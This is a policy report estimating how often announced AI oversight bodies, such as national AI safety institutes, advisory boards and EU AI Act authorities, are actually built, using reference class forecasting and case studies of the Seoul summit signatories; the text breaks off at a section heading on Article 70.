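# Base rates for whether announced AI oversight institutions get built

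## What is being counted: announcements, stages and reference classes

An AI oversight institution is a public office, international body or company board whose job is to supervise how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, international organisations and companies have announced many of them. Some opened within months, some exist in little more than name, and some were never created. These outcomes are an obvious starting point for estimating how likely a newly announced institution is to become a working office.

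The British and Canadian cases show the range of outcomes. The British government started a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into an AI Safety Institute that November, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022) promised an office under a new AI and Data Commissioner as part of a bill tabled in June 2022. The bill went no further after Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), so the office was not created.

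### Forecasting from the plan and from the record

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which an outcome happened. The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Suppose governments had announced twenty AI institutes and fifteen had opened. The base rate would be 75 per cent, and a forecaster would start from that figure on hearing of a twenty-first. The discount is the difference between the 100 per cent implied by taking the new announcement at its word and the probability that the record supports, in this example 25 percentage points.

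To judge whether an announced institution will be built, most people start with the plan itself. They notice that the minister seems keen, the Treasury has agreed a sum, or the likely director has a good reputation. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the "internal approach" and contrasted it with an "external approach" based on how similar plans turned out. The usual terms today are inside view and outside view, which LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* traces to a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. People have since used "outside view" for other kinds of reasoning, but the narrow meaning, an estimate based on a class of earlier cases, is the useful one.

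Forecasts made without a reference class are prone to what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate a project's time or cost even after long experience of similar projects that overran. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people often make the error even when they are penalized for guessing low. Kahneman and Tversky thought the deeper cause was that people have poor intuitions about how small risks combine. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, the workers do not strike and the weather holds. The chance of at least one mishap may be large even though each is unlikely.

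The same arithmetic applies to an oversight body. To go from an announcement to a working office, it needs a legal basis, money, staff and a first piece of work. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the office opens about 66% of the time. Adding two more steps with the same odds, actually using its powers and surviving for three years, lowers the figure to 53%. The odds are invented, but they show how a plan with no obvious weak point can still have only about an even chance of success.

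In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) repeats a story Kahneman liked to tell that contrasts the two views. Kahneman had joined a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

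Writing in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman attributed the closeness of that match to luck and refused to treat it as evidence for the method. In general, a well-chosen reference class shows only roughly where the answer lies, and the details of the case can then move the estimate up or down. The story's ending also matters for AI bodies, because the curriculum did eventually exist and would have counted as a success if existence were the only test.

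Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the spread of outcomes in that class, and places the new project within that spread. The need was clear in transport, where rail projects had cost on average 44.7 per cent more than forecast and roads 20.4 per cent more, with no improvement over seventy years of data. None of the several hundred forecasts that Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed had used a reference class. Britain's Treasury and Department for Transport adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

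Two explanations for such errors also apply to political promises. Promoters may sincerely overestimate a project's prospects (optimism bias), or they may deliberately exaggerate them because the project competes with others for money and approval (strategic misrepresentation). Flyvbjerg expects strategic misrepresentation to dominate where political pressure is high, as it is for a minister who publicly announces an AI body. A forecaster using a base rate doesn't need to decide which explanation applies, because the rate is calculated from outcomes.

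Flyvbjerg says that experiments by Kahneman and others showed reference class forecasting to be more accurate than conventional forecasting, but he has an interest in the method, having built the British department's version with the consultancy Cowi. Kahneman and Tversky were more guarded in 1977, saying that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their own corrective procedure. All three concede that the method is weaker where precedents are few. AI looks like such a field, though it would be easy to make too much of this.

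Governments are used to setting up an office with a director, a budget and a lease, even when the technology it inspects is new.

### What counts as an announcement

An announcement is a public statement, by someone with authority to act, that a named or described body will be created. "Authority to act" means the power to take the next step, even without the power to create the body. For example, a Canadian minister's promise of a commissioner's office counts because the minister could table the bill that contained it, even though the minister could not pass the bill.

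Scholars' proposals do not count, however detailed. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on building institutions for AI governance, lists proposals from 2018 to 2020 for an international coordinating committee, an international regulatory agency and a coordinating committee for the G20. None of the people who proposed these bodies had the power to create them. The paper also assumes that the bodies AI governance still lacks "will eventually come into existence", which is the assumption a base rate is meant to test.

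The definition also excludes softer official language, such as when leaders at a summit agree to consider a new body or a minister promises to explore one. Neither has said that the body will exist, so they haven't broken a promise if it doesn't exist five years later. A fair test is whether a reader could later say that the speaker had failed to deliver the body.

Bills are harder to classify because in many countries any member of the legislature can introduce one. Counting the bodies in every bill would include many that nobody in power meant to build, which would push the base rate towards zero for reasons that have little to do with broken promises. A workable rule is to count a body if the government sponsors the bill or the legislature passes it, and to treat a lone member's bill as a proposal.

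An announced body that has not opened by the date of counting is cancelled if its sponsors dropped it, an executive vetoed it, or its bill failed. Otherwise it is pending. Canada now has one of each. The commissioner's office is cancelled, and lawyers interviewed for Mach's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* expected safeguards to come through several laws instead of one successor act. According to the AI Governance Tracker's *Timeline*, a minister has introduced Bill C-36, which would set up a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission without reviving the old AI act. That commission is a separate, pending case, so the commissioner's office would still count as cancelled if the commission opened.

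### Seven stages and how to check them

Whether an institution counts as built depends on the stage being measured, because a body can have a legal basis but no staff, or staff but no work. This report therefore uses seven stages, each with a test that requires only public documents.

| Stage | Test an outsider can apply |
|---|---|
| Announced | A dated public statement, by someone with authority to act, that the body will exist |
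| Legally founded | A law, decree, charter or ministerial decision in force that sets up the body |
| Funded | A budget line, grant or host's accounts that give it money |
| Staffed | A named head in post and other people at work |
| Operational | Head, staff and money, plus at least one published output or official act within its remit |
| Using its powers | A documented use of a main power in its founding text, such as an order, an inspection or a fine |
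| Still working after three years | Three years after it became operational: a head, a current budget, and an output or act from the past twelve months |

Institutions usually go through the stages in this order, but they sometimes reach a later stage first. For example, a ministry can lend staff to an office months before anyone signs the founding decree.

The test of whether a body has used its powers needs adjusting for bodies that have few. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. It found 31 bodies created specifically for AI, only four of which hold enforcement powers. An AI safety institute, a government technical body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually has no power to regulate.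 A fair equivalent for such a body is whether it has performed its central task, and publishing the results of one model test is enough.

*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests finer measures: how fast a body investigates, how late its guidance arrives and whether it has enough staff. It compares such a framework to the numerical standards of bank regulation and says that nobody has yet proposed one for AI.

 

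Hardly any AI bodies are old enough for the three-year test. Britain's institute, which the OECD describes as the first government-backed AI safety body in the world, turned three only in November 2026, and its imitators are younger. For most AI bodies the entry in the last row should be "too early to tell", and a forecaster who wants survival rates has to take them from older fields.

### Hard cases

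Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, the AI Safety Institute that November, and the AI Security Institute in 2025. Counting every name would yield four successes from one team. The sensible rule is to count one body for as long as staff, money and core task carry over. The institute in the opening example appeared quickly partly because the taskforce had already been running for seven months, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast a government can build from nothing.

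Designation gives a new AI oversight task to an existing body, while creation sets up a new one. The distinction has a large effect on any count because governments mostly designate. Schwab and colleagues recorded 144 bodies with some part in governing general-purpose AI. Of these, 31 were made for the purpose, 84 were older bodies that had acquired a formal AI mandate, and 29 were older bodies whose ordinary functions happened to cover AI. Only nine of the 144 were dedicated AI regulators. A designated body has a head, a budget and staff from the first day, so it passes the early stages automatically. Counting designations together with creations would make governments look much better at building institutions than they are. Designations are better judged by whether the new duty came with its own people and money, and whether the regulator has acted on it.

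A body with a director and no budget has passed the founding stage if a legal text exists, but it is neither funded nor operational. A body housed inside a larger one, however, may have money without a budget line under its own name. Canada's AI Safety Institute operates within the federal industry department, according to the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), and Japan's operates within the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to the OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026). The host's accounts or a staff list can show whether such an institute is funded.

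A council that meets but publishes nothing is the hardest case to classify. Under the definition it is not operational, because outsiders can point to no output or official act. That may be unfair to a body that advises ministers in private or tests models under secrecy rules, but if the sponsor's word were enough, almost any body that meets would qualify. Published minutes or a formal recommendation would be enough to change the classification. Until then, the best entry is "not shown to be operational", with the reason beside it so that readers who prefer a looser standard can recount.

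### The missing denominator

The base rate is the number of announced AI oversight bodies that were built, divided by the total number announced. The bodies that were built are easy to find because they have websites, publish reports and have directors who give speeches. The total is harder to count because bodies that came to nothing tend to leave little record, and press offices rarely announce that a promised body has been dropped.

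Counting only institutions that exist creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), lists AI safety institutes or their equivalents as established in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. The list is useful as a directory, but using it as a sample gives a success rate of 100 per cent because it includes only institutions that were established.

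Partial searches also overstate the base rate. Suppose six of ten announcements led to an office. A researcher who looks back some years later finds all six offices but only one of the four failures, and reports a rate of six out of seven, or 86 per cent, instead of 60 per cent. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns that the past projects people recall are also typically the successful ones, and calls gathering cases with valid data the hardest and slowest part of reference class forecasting.

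Some failures are also more visible than others. Canada's bill had a number and a sponsor, and it was before Parliament for about two and a half years. Within weeks of its end, Attard-Frost (2025) published *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, asking what should come next.

A committee that a minister mentioned once in a speech can disappear without a record. Bodies that need a law may seem to fail more often than bodies a minister can create alone, partly because their failures are easier to find.

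The remedy is to fix the sample before looking at the outcomes. A researcher chooses documents written when the promises were made, such as national strategies, summit declarations or company pledges, lists every body they promise, and then checks what happened to each one. The researcher also needs a rule for choosing the documents, such as including every AI strategy that a G7 government published in a given year. Choosing documents because they contain a famous success or fiasco reintroduces the bias.

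Documents from the time preserve details that later accounts leave out, such as timetables that can be compared with events. The Government of Canada text planned for the rules to be in force two years after the bill became law: six months of consultation on regulations, twelve of drafting, three of further consultation and three to bring the rules into force. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, collected the text in September 2024 but still labelled the act as proposed and not yet enacted long after the bill had died. Such an archive is good evidence of what governments promised, but finding out what happened next requires a second source.

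### The OECD database as a source of cases

The OECD's database is the obvious candidate for a ready-made sample. It began in 2019, and infoDOCKET's *Introducing GAIIN* (2025) reported its relaunch in July 2025, by which time it held more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. One of its status labels is "proposed or under development", so in principle it could include initiatives that have only been promised as well as those that have been carried out.

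The OECD guidance of February 2023 explains that government representatives, known as national contact points, report their own countries' policies to the database through a survey. On governance, the survey asks which bodies "have been established", so a promised body does not fit the question, and a government has little reason to report one it has quietly dropped. The guidance also encourages contact points to edit outdated answers. This keeps the database useful for policymakers, but it can erase the original promise that a forecaster needs.

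Another weakness is that OECD analysts wrote the current entries for Britain, Canada and Japan already knowing that the institutes had opened. They added Britain's on 17 July 2026, 32 months after the institute was founded, and Canada's on 20 July, 20 months after the government announced the institute. Japan's followed on 30 July.

Susan Ariel Aaronson, a scholar of digital trade, checked the older version entry by entry in *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a study for the Canadian think tank CIGI. As of August 2022 the site held 814 initiatives, of which 30 were blank and four were duplicates. Governments said they had evaluated 48 of the rest, but Aaronson could find only four evaluations. Some entries were inaccurate or out of date, and for some she found no sign that the government had done what it reported. OECD staff told her that contact points may lack complete information from all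 the agencies that work on AI. Aaronson was studying evaluation, but her audit also shows that a listing doesn't prove a body works.

Oversight bodies also make up a small share of the entries. Aaronson classed 82 entries as new government bodies and 31 as advisory bodies, together about one in seven of the usable entries. The rest included strategies, grants and computing platforms. The current site still lists tax-office chatbots and translation tools alongside governance frameworks. Schwab and colleagues add that it records which instruments a country has and their status, but not what duties those instruments impose or on whom.

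The live database is a poor source for a sample of announcements, but a decent place to look up a body that an older document promised. An old copy would be more useful than the current site because the 82 new bodies that governments had reported by August 2022 form a fixed group, and someone could check how many still operate. That would measure survival, but not how many promised bodies never reached the list.

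### No published rate, and a way to sort the cases

Nobody appears to have published a base rate for AI oversight bodies. The closest study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies against the eight commitments those firms made in 2023. They judged what companies had publicly disclosed about their conduct and did not count institutions. Schwab and colleagues' census is closer in subject, but it covers bodies in the law and policy documents of 2026 and does not measure how many earlier promises lapsed. It includes one body that does not exist, Kenya's Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, which so far appears only in a bill before committee.

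The counts that follow therefore come from named cases, assembled one at a time, which lets a sceptical reader check each one. There are few cases, however, and in a group of ten a single disputed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points.

Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off between size and similarity. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who wants to predict a novel's sales and could compare it with all hardcover novels, a large but mixed class, or with the author's earlier books, which are more similar but few. For AI bodies, "everything anyone has announced" is too mixed, and "safety institutes announced by this government" may contain one case or none.

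It is better to group the cases by who must act to keep the promise, because that determines how many people can stop it. Canada's government did not get its planned commissioner because the bill to create the post did not pass. The same government announced a safety institute in November 2024 and housed it in an existing department, which required no new act of Parliament. The cases therefore fall into five groups: bodies that one government can create by its own decision; authorities that states already have a legal duty to set up, as under the EU's AI Act; regulators that need new legislation; international bodies that need the agreement of other countries; and company oversight boards, which depend on the companies they are meant to oversee.

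## Institutes and boards that a government can create by its own decision

A promise to create an AI oversight body is easiest to keep when one government can do it by its own decision. A ministry already has legal status, a payroll, a budget and a building, so to open an AI institute the minister has to choose a director, transfer some officials and money, and name the unit. Legislators may later object to the spending, but the unit can exist without their vote.

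One such body is Britain's AI Security Institute, which describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The department put it inside its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

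The quick route has limits, because a minister can't give a new unit powers that the ministry lacks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. Pay can also be a problem. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) favours making Germany's new institute a state-owned company, which could pay experts more than ordinary federal staff earn and carry money over from one year to the next. Both freedoms would depend on legislation, so a government can open an office quickly and still need parliament to strengthen it later.

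### What the Seoul signatories promised

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) gives a list of governments that was fixed before most of the outcomes were known. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the statement on 21 May 2024 at a summit in South Korea. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

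None of the eleven signatories promised an institute in the statement, so a signatory without one would not be breaking a promise made there. They "commend the collective work to create or expand" such institutions and record a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), to which they annexed the statement, is no firmer. Its participants "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand safety institutes or other relevant bodies.

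Many people have read more into the statement than it said. In a press release the same day, the UK government said the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch" a network. Pralle and colleagues describe Germany's 2026 decision as carrying out a commitment made in Seoul. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up organisations like Britain's, and link the figure to the announcement of the Seoul agreement. Britain had ten fellow signatories, counting the EU, so they appear to have counted signatories rather than institutes.

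For the base rate, signing at Seoul only puts a government on the list. Its announcement is whatever it said, before or after Seoul, about a body of its own.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had established institutes since November 2023 and that the EU had set up its AI Office, which has a safety unit. Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre in May 2024, the month of the summit. The other six signatories had no institute open when they signed, so they are a better test of whether governments follow through on stated intentions.

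### What the eleven had built by late 2026

The table gives opening dates, with an early output or official act as evidence that the body was working.

| Signatory | Announced | Opened | Legal form | Early output or act | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 | Directorate of a ministry | Tests of unreleased models | Operational; renamed once |
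| United States | November 2023 | Early 2024 | Unit inside NIST | Strategic vision, May 2024 | Open, with an acting head; renamed twice |
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | Unit inside a government IT agency | Guide to safety evaluation, 2024 | Operational |
| European Union | January 2024 | Early 2024 | Office of the European Commission | Technical dialogue with the US institute, July 2024 | Operational, with regulatory powers |
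| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024 | Existing research centre, by designation | Paper on testing whole AI systems, 2026 | Operational |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | Unit inside the industry department | Paper on what evaluators should share, 2026 | Operational |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | Unit inside a state research institute | Share in the network's first guide, 2026 | Operational, on a generous reading |
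| France | May 2024, as an evaluation centre | January 2025 | Partnership of four existing bodies | Paper on testing priorities, 2026 | Operational |
| Australia | November 2025 | Planned for early 2026 | Unit inside the industry department | None confirmed | Not shown to be operational |
| Germany | June 2026 | August 2026 | Virtual unit in two agencies | None confirmed | Open, but not shown to be operational |
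| Italy | No institute known | – | – | – | Two older agencies have AI duties |

Canada announced its institute in April 2024, when the deputy prime minister set aside money for it, and launched it that November. Italy's AI law makes the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency the national AI authorities, according to AgID's *Artificial Intelligence*. The law gives supervisory duties to existing agencies, so Italy has neither kept nor broken a promise to build an institute.

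The next table shows the share of signatories that reached each stage, for all eleven and for the six that had nothing open at the time of the summit.

| Stage reached by late 2026 | All 11 signatories | The 6 without an open institute in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 10 (91%) | 5 (83%) |
| Legally founded | At least 9 (82%) | At least 4 (67%) |
| Funded, directly or through a host | At least 9 (82%) | At least 4 (67%) |
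| Staffed, with a named head | At least 8 (73%) | At least 3 (50%) |
| Operational | 8 (73%) | 3 (50%) |
| Central task performed in public | At least 2 (18%) | None confirmed |
| Still working after three years | 1 of the 1 old enough | None old enough |

The 73 per cent figure overstates how often governments followed through, because five of the eight successes were already in place when the leaders signed. Of the other six signatories, three had an operational institute two and a half years later.

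A forecaster who hears a new announcement needs a narrower measure: how often a body opens once a government has said it will create one. This measure excludes Italy, which announced nothing; Singapore, which designated an existing centre; and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act and belongs with the authorities that act requires. Of the eight remaining announcements, six (75 per cent) led to operational institutes, and the other two, in Australia and Germany, date from the past thirteen months. No government on the list cancelled an institute before it opened. The rate will rise to eight out of eight if both recent institutes start publishing. It is five out of eight for now if a stricter reader does not count South Korea's institute as operational because its clearest output is a shared one.

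Italy is the only signatory with nothing to show in the table, so it is the only one that could have promised an institute and quietly dropped it. But leaders who sign a statement praising safety institutes are more likely than others to want one, and all eleven signatories are rich, so the rate is a poor guide to what a poorer or less willing government would do.

The operational stage is also easy to pass. The Canadian, French and Singaporean outputs in the table are short papers on how to test AI. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision a test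 will inform. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI product, not only the model inside it. The papers are real work within each institute's remit, but they don't report test results. Only the British and American institutes in the table clearly meet the stricter standard of having published findings about particular models.

A lack of early public information was a weak sign of failure. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, October 2024) found no public updates on Canada's institute and too little information to tell whether Singapore's had changed its work. It described France's only as a possible new trend. All three had published by mid-2026, so it would have been wrong to count them in 2024 as institutions that existed only on paper.

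### Germany's institute and the word "operational"

Whether Germany's institute counts as built can depend heavily on the definition. The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit. Twelve weeks later, on 31 August, the government announced that it had founded the institute. Invest in Berlin, the city's business promotion site, reported that the institute had "officially opened its doors".

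The German institute opened as a virtual one. Germany's cybersecurity office covers security and its network regulator covers safety, both using capacity they already had. In early August, a ministry spokesperson reportedly said that this core was operational and that talks with British and French counterparts had begun. But Pralle and colleagues name neither a director nor a published output, and the government had told parliament in July that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure. For now, the institute is best recorded as "not shown to be operational".

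Having two regulators host the institute may also make companies hesitate to give it confidential access, because a host could use what the institute learns against them. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings about risk with its hosts. France also relied on existing bodies. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) links four of them without creating a separate legal entity, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). Such arrangements let a government announce an institute within weeks, but they make it harder to say what is new about it.

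### India, Kenya and China

Institutes outside the Seoul list are a weaker sample because they become known only when someone announces or lists them. India's government announced an institute in January 2025 as a hub working with universities and research bodies. Because those partners already existed, it is hard to say when such an institute opens or whether it has closed.

Kenya has belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes since its first meeting in November 2024. ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes its debut* (2024) described those attending as "AI safety institutes and government-mandated offices", so a country could join without having an institute. Australia joined a year before it announced one. Directories list a Kenyan institute, but Kenya's membership in the network is poor evidence that it has a working one.

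China's AI Safety Network is another borderline case. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that it brought together several Chinese organisations but had weak links to the government and no public record of action. It wasn't an announcement under the definition used here, because nobody with authority to act had promised a public body. None of these cases is a clear success or a clear failure, so a percentage would be falsely precise.

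### The British institute since 2023

Britain is the strongest case in the sample. Because the taskforce had started early, ministers could present the institute as already built at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it has since found dozens of vulnerabilities in AI models before their release. They also credit it with drawing technical talent into government and building testing tools that safety non-profits have adopted. They call it "highly effective" but argue that its way of working needs to change.

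The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, just after a Paris summit where the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had disparaged "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications and not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has continued testing, and its recent work includes experiments on how AI models persuade people and a comparison of the hacking ability of open and closed models.

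The UK AI Security Institute's weak point is still its access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that its early access to the most advanced models was under threat. A month earlier, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described its position as delicate amid growing calls for regulation. The government has not kept its promise to put the institute on a legal footing. Even so, the institute has passed the three-year test and has two directors in post, de Zoete and Burnikell, whose names appear on the 2026 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

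### The American institute and its new names

The American institute also began well. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety and filled several other senior posts, according to NIST. The institute published a strategic vision in May 2024 and draft guidance for developers that summer, and made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In November it hosted the first meeting of the international network in San Francisco.

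No statute required the administration to keep the institute, and its position weakened as soon as the presidency changed hands. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure and NIST had no permanent director. Axios reported that the Trump administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of recently hired staff, and that nobody from the institute had been invited to the Paris summit.

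The administration kept the institute anyway. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said, while promising that the centre would keep commercial AI secure. It stayed inside NIST (NIST, 2025). By March 2026 its focus areas included spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China and securing AI systems, as NIST (2026) told its advisory committee.

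The centre took on more work in 2026 while its leadership kept changing. The administration hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Between the firing and Fall's resignation, the centre signed agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

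In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The article relayed a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. By August, members of Congress were asking about the lack of public reports.

The centre changed its name again in the autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new name as part of a wider effort by the president and technology executives to improve AI's image.

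NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the centre as a research unit reporting directly to NIST's director. But two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that politics would bias the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

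### Does a renamed body count as the one the government announced?

The argument for counting CAISI as the 2023 institute is that it has operated continuously. It remains in the same agency and still tests advanced models under voluntary agreements, two of which began under the old name. Britain's taskforce and institute count as one body for the same reason, and it would be inconsistent to drop that rule because a new government dislikes the old name. New governments often change the priorities of ordinary departments, and those departments are still considered open.

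The case against counting the institute as built is that people cared about the announcement because of what the institute would do. Biden's administration announced a safety institute. The next administration described safety rules as a burden on innovators, gave the institute commercial and strategic aims, and stopped it publishing reports on models. Someone who bet in 2023 that the United States would have a public source of safety findings in 2026 could reasonably say that the bet had failed, even though the office was still open.

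Both arguments are sound, but they answer different forecasting questions. If the question is whether an announced body opens, the United States counts as a success, because its institute published guidance and signed agreements under its original name and mission, and the events of 2025 don't change that result. For survival, it is better to record separate results for the organisation and its function. Britain's institute survives on both counts, because it has continued testing and publishing. The American institute survives as an organisation, but the survival of its public function is in doubt.

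The three-year test for the American centre is due around May 2027, counting from the strategic vision. The centre would pass easily today because it has an acting head, a budget and the testing agreements of May 2026. If the pause on reports continues and the centre signs no new agreements, outsiders will have little left to check by May 2027.

A forecaster can avoid most of this trouble by settling the question's wording in advance. "Will the institute exist in 2029?" and "Will it publish a safety test of a new model in 2029?" may have very different answers, and the second question is usually closer to what people want to know.

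### The network of institutes

The Seoul signatories shared one ambition, a network, and it formed quickly. It first met in San Francisco six months after the signing, with ten members. Nine of them had signed in Seoul, and the tenth was Kenya. Germany and Italy had signed but did not join, and neither was on the member list in 2026.

The network needed no treaty, because each government could join by sending officials from an institute or office it already controlled. In that respect, it is much closer to a ministry's own unit than to an international agency. It also fits the seven stages poorly, because it works through its members and has a coordinator instead of a director and staff.

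At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members dropped "safety institutes" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States, which hosted the meeting, remains a member. In February 2026, NIST said its centre would use the network to advocate for American interests as well as for sound measurement (NIST, 2026).

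The network's work has become more technical and concrete. Members reported areas of agreement on evaluation in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* in February 2026. Their first formal guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), came out in July, when members met in Seoul. It covers the automated testing of language models, including how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. The guide appeared twenty months after the network's first meeting and is not binding, but the network has outlasted a change of government in its first host country.

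### Advisory boards and how they end

Advisory boards are even easier to create than institutes. A minister invites some well-known people, a few officials serve as the secretariat, and the board can meet within weeks. British and American governments created three prominent boards this way. All three started work and published, but none still exists in the form its government announced.

The British government promised an AI Council in an industrial plan of April 2018 and named its members, who came from business and universities, in May 2019. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap in which it urged the government to adopt a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September. The government closed the council in 2023, the same year it created the Foundation Model Taskforce.

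The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was larger, with its own staff inside a government department and a board of outside experts. The Treasury announced it in the November 2017 budget, and its first chair started in 2018. It published a substantial review of bias in automated decisions in 2020. The board closed in September 2023, and in February 2024 the department renamed the remaining staff the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. By the test of staff and task, part of the centre survived, but it no longer had an independent board.

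The American board lasted the shortest time, nine months from the naming of its members. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order requiring the Department of Homeland Security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The department named 22 members in April 2024, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. That November it published a framework, developed with the board, for using AI safely in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the order, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees.

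These three boards were easy to find because they are well known, so the fact that all three closed can't be used to estimate a survival rate. The closures do show how easily a government can close such a body. No legislature had voted to create these boards, so closing them didn't require a legislative vote. Ministers can let the members' terms run out or move the secretariat to other work, and a department can dismiss several boards with one memo.

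Institutes have survived better than boards so far. Closing either one deprives a government of advice, but closing an institute also means losing trained staff, testing tools and agreements with companies. In early 2025, the Trump administration inherited a board and an institute created under Biden, neither protected by statute. It ended the board within days and kept the institute under a new name.

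## Authorities and standards that the EU AI Act already requires

The EU's AI Act legally obliges member states to have certain authorities in place, whereas a minister who announces an AI institute can drop the idea without breaking any law. The member states' record therefore shows how much a legal duty helps. It is also the cleanest available sample for a base rate, because the Act gave 27 states the same task and the same deadline, 2 August 2025, and states that did nothing are as easy to count as those that acted.

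The legal duty to designate authorities helped less than one might expect. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine of the 27 states (33 per cent) had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, according to the tracker of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Another twelve had partly met the requirement, and six had designated nobody. The governments' own ministers had adopted the Act in the EU's Council on 21 May 2024, the same day that leaders agreed the Seoul statement.

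### What Article 70 asks of each state

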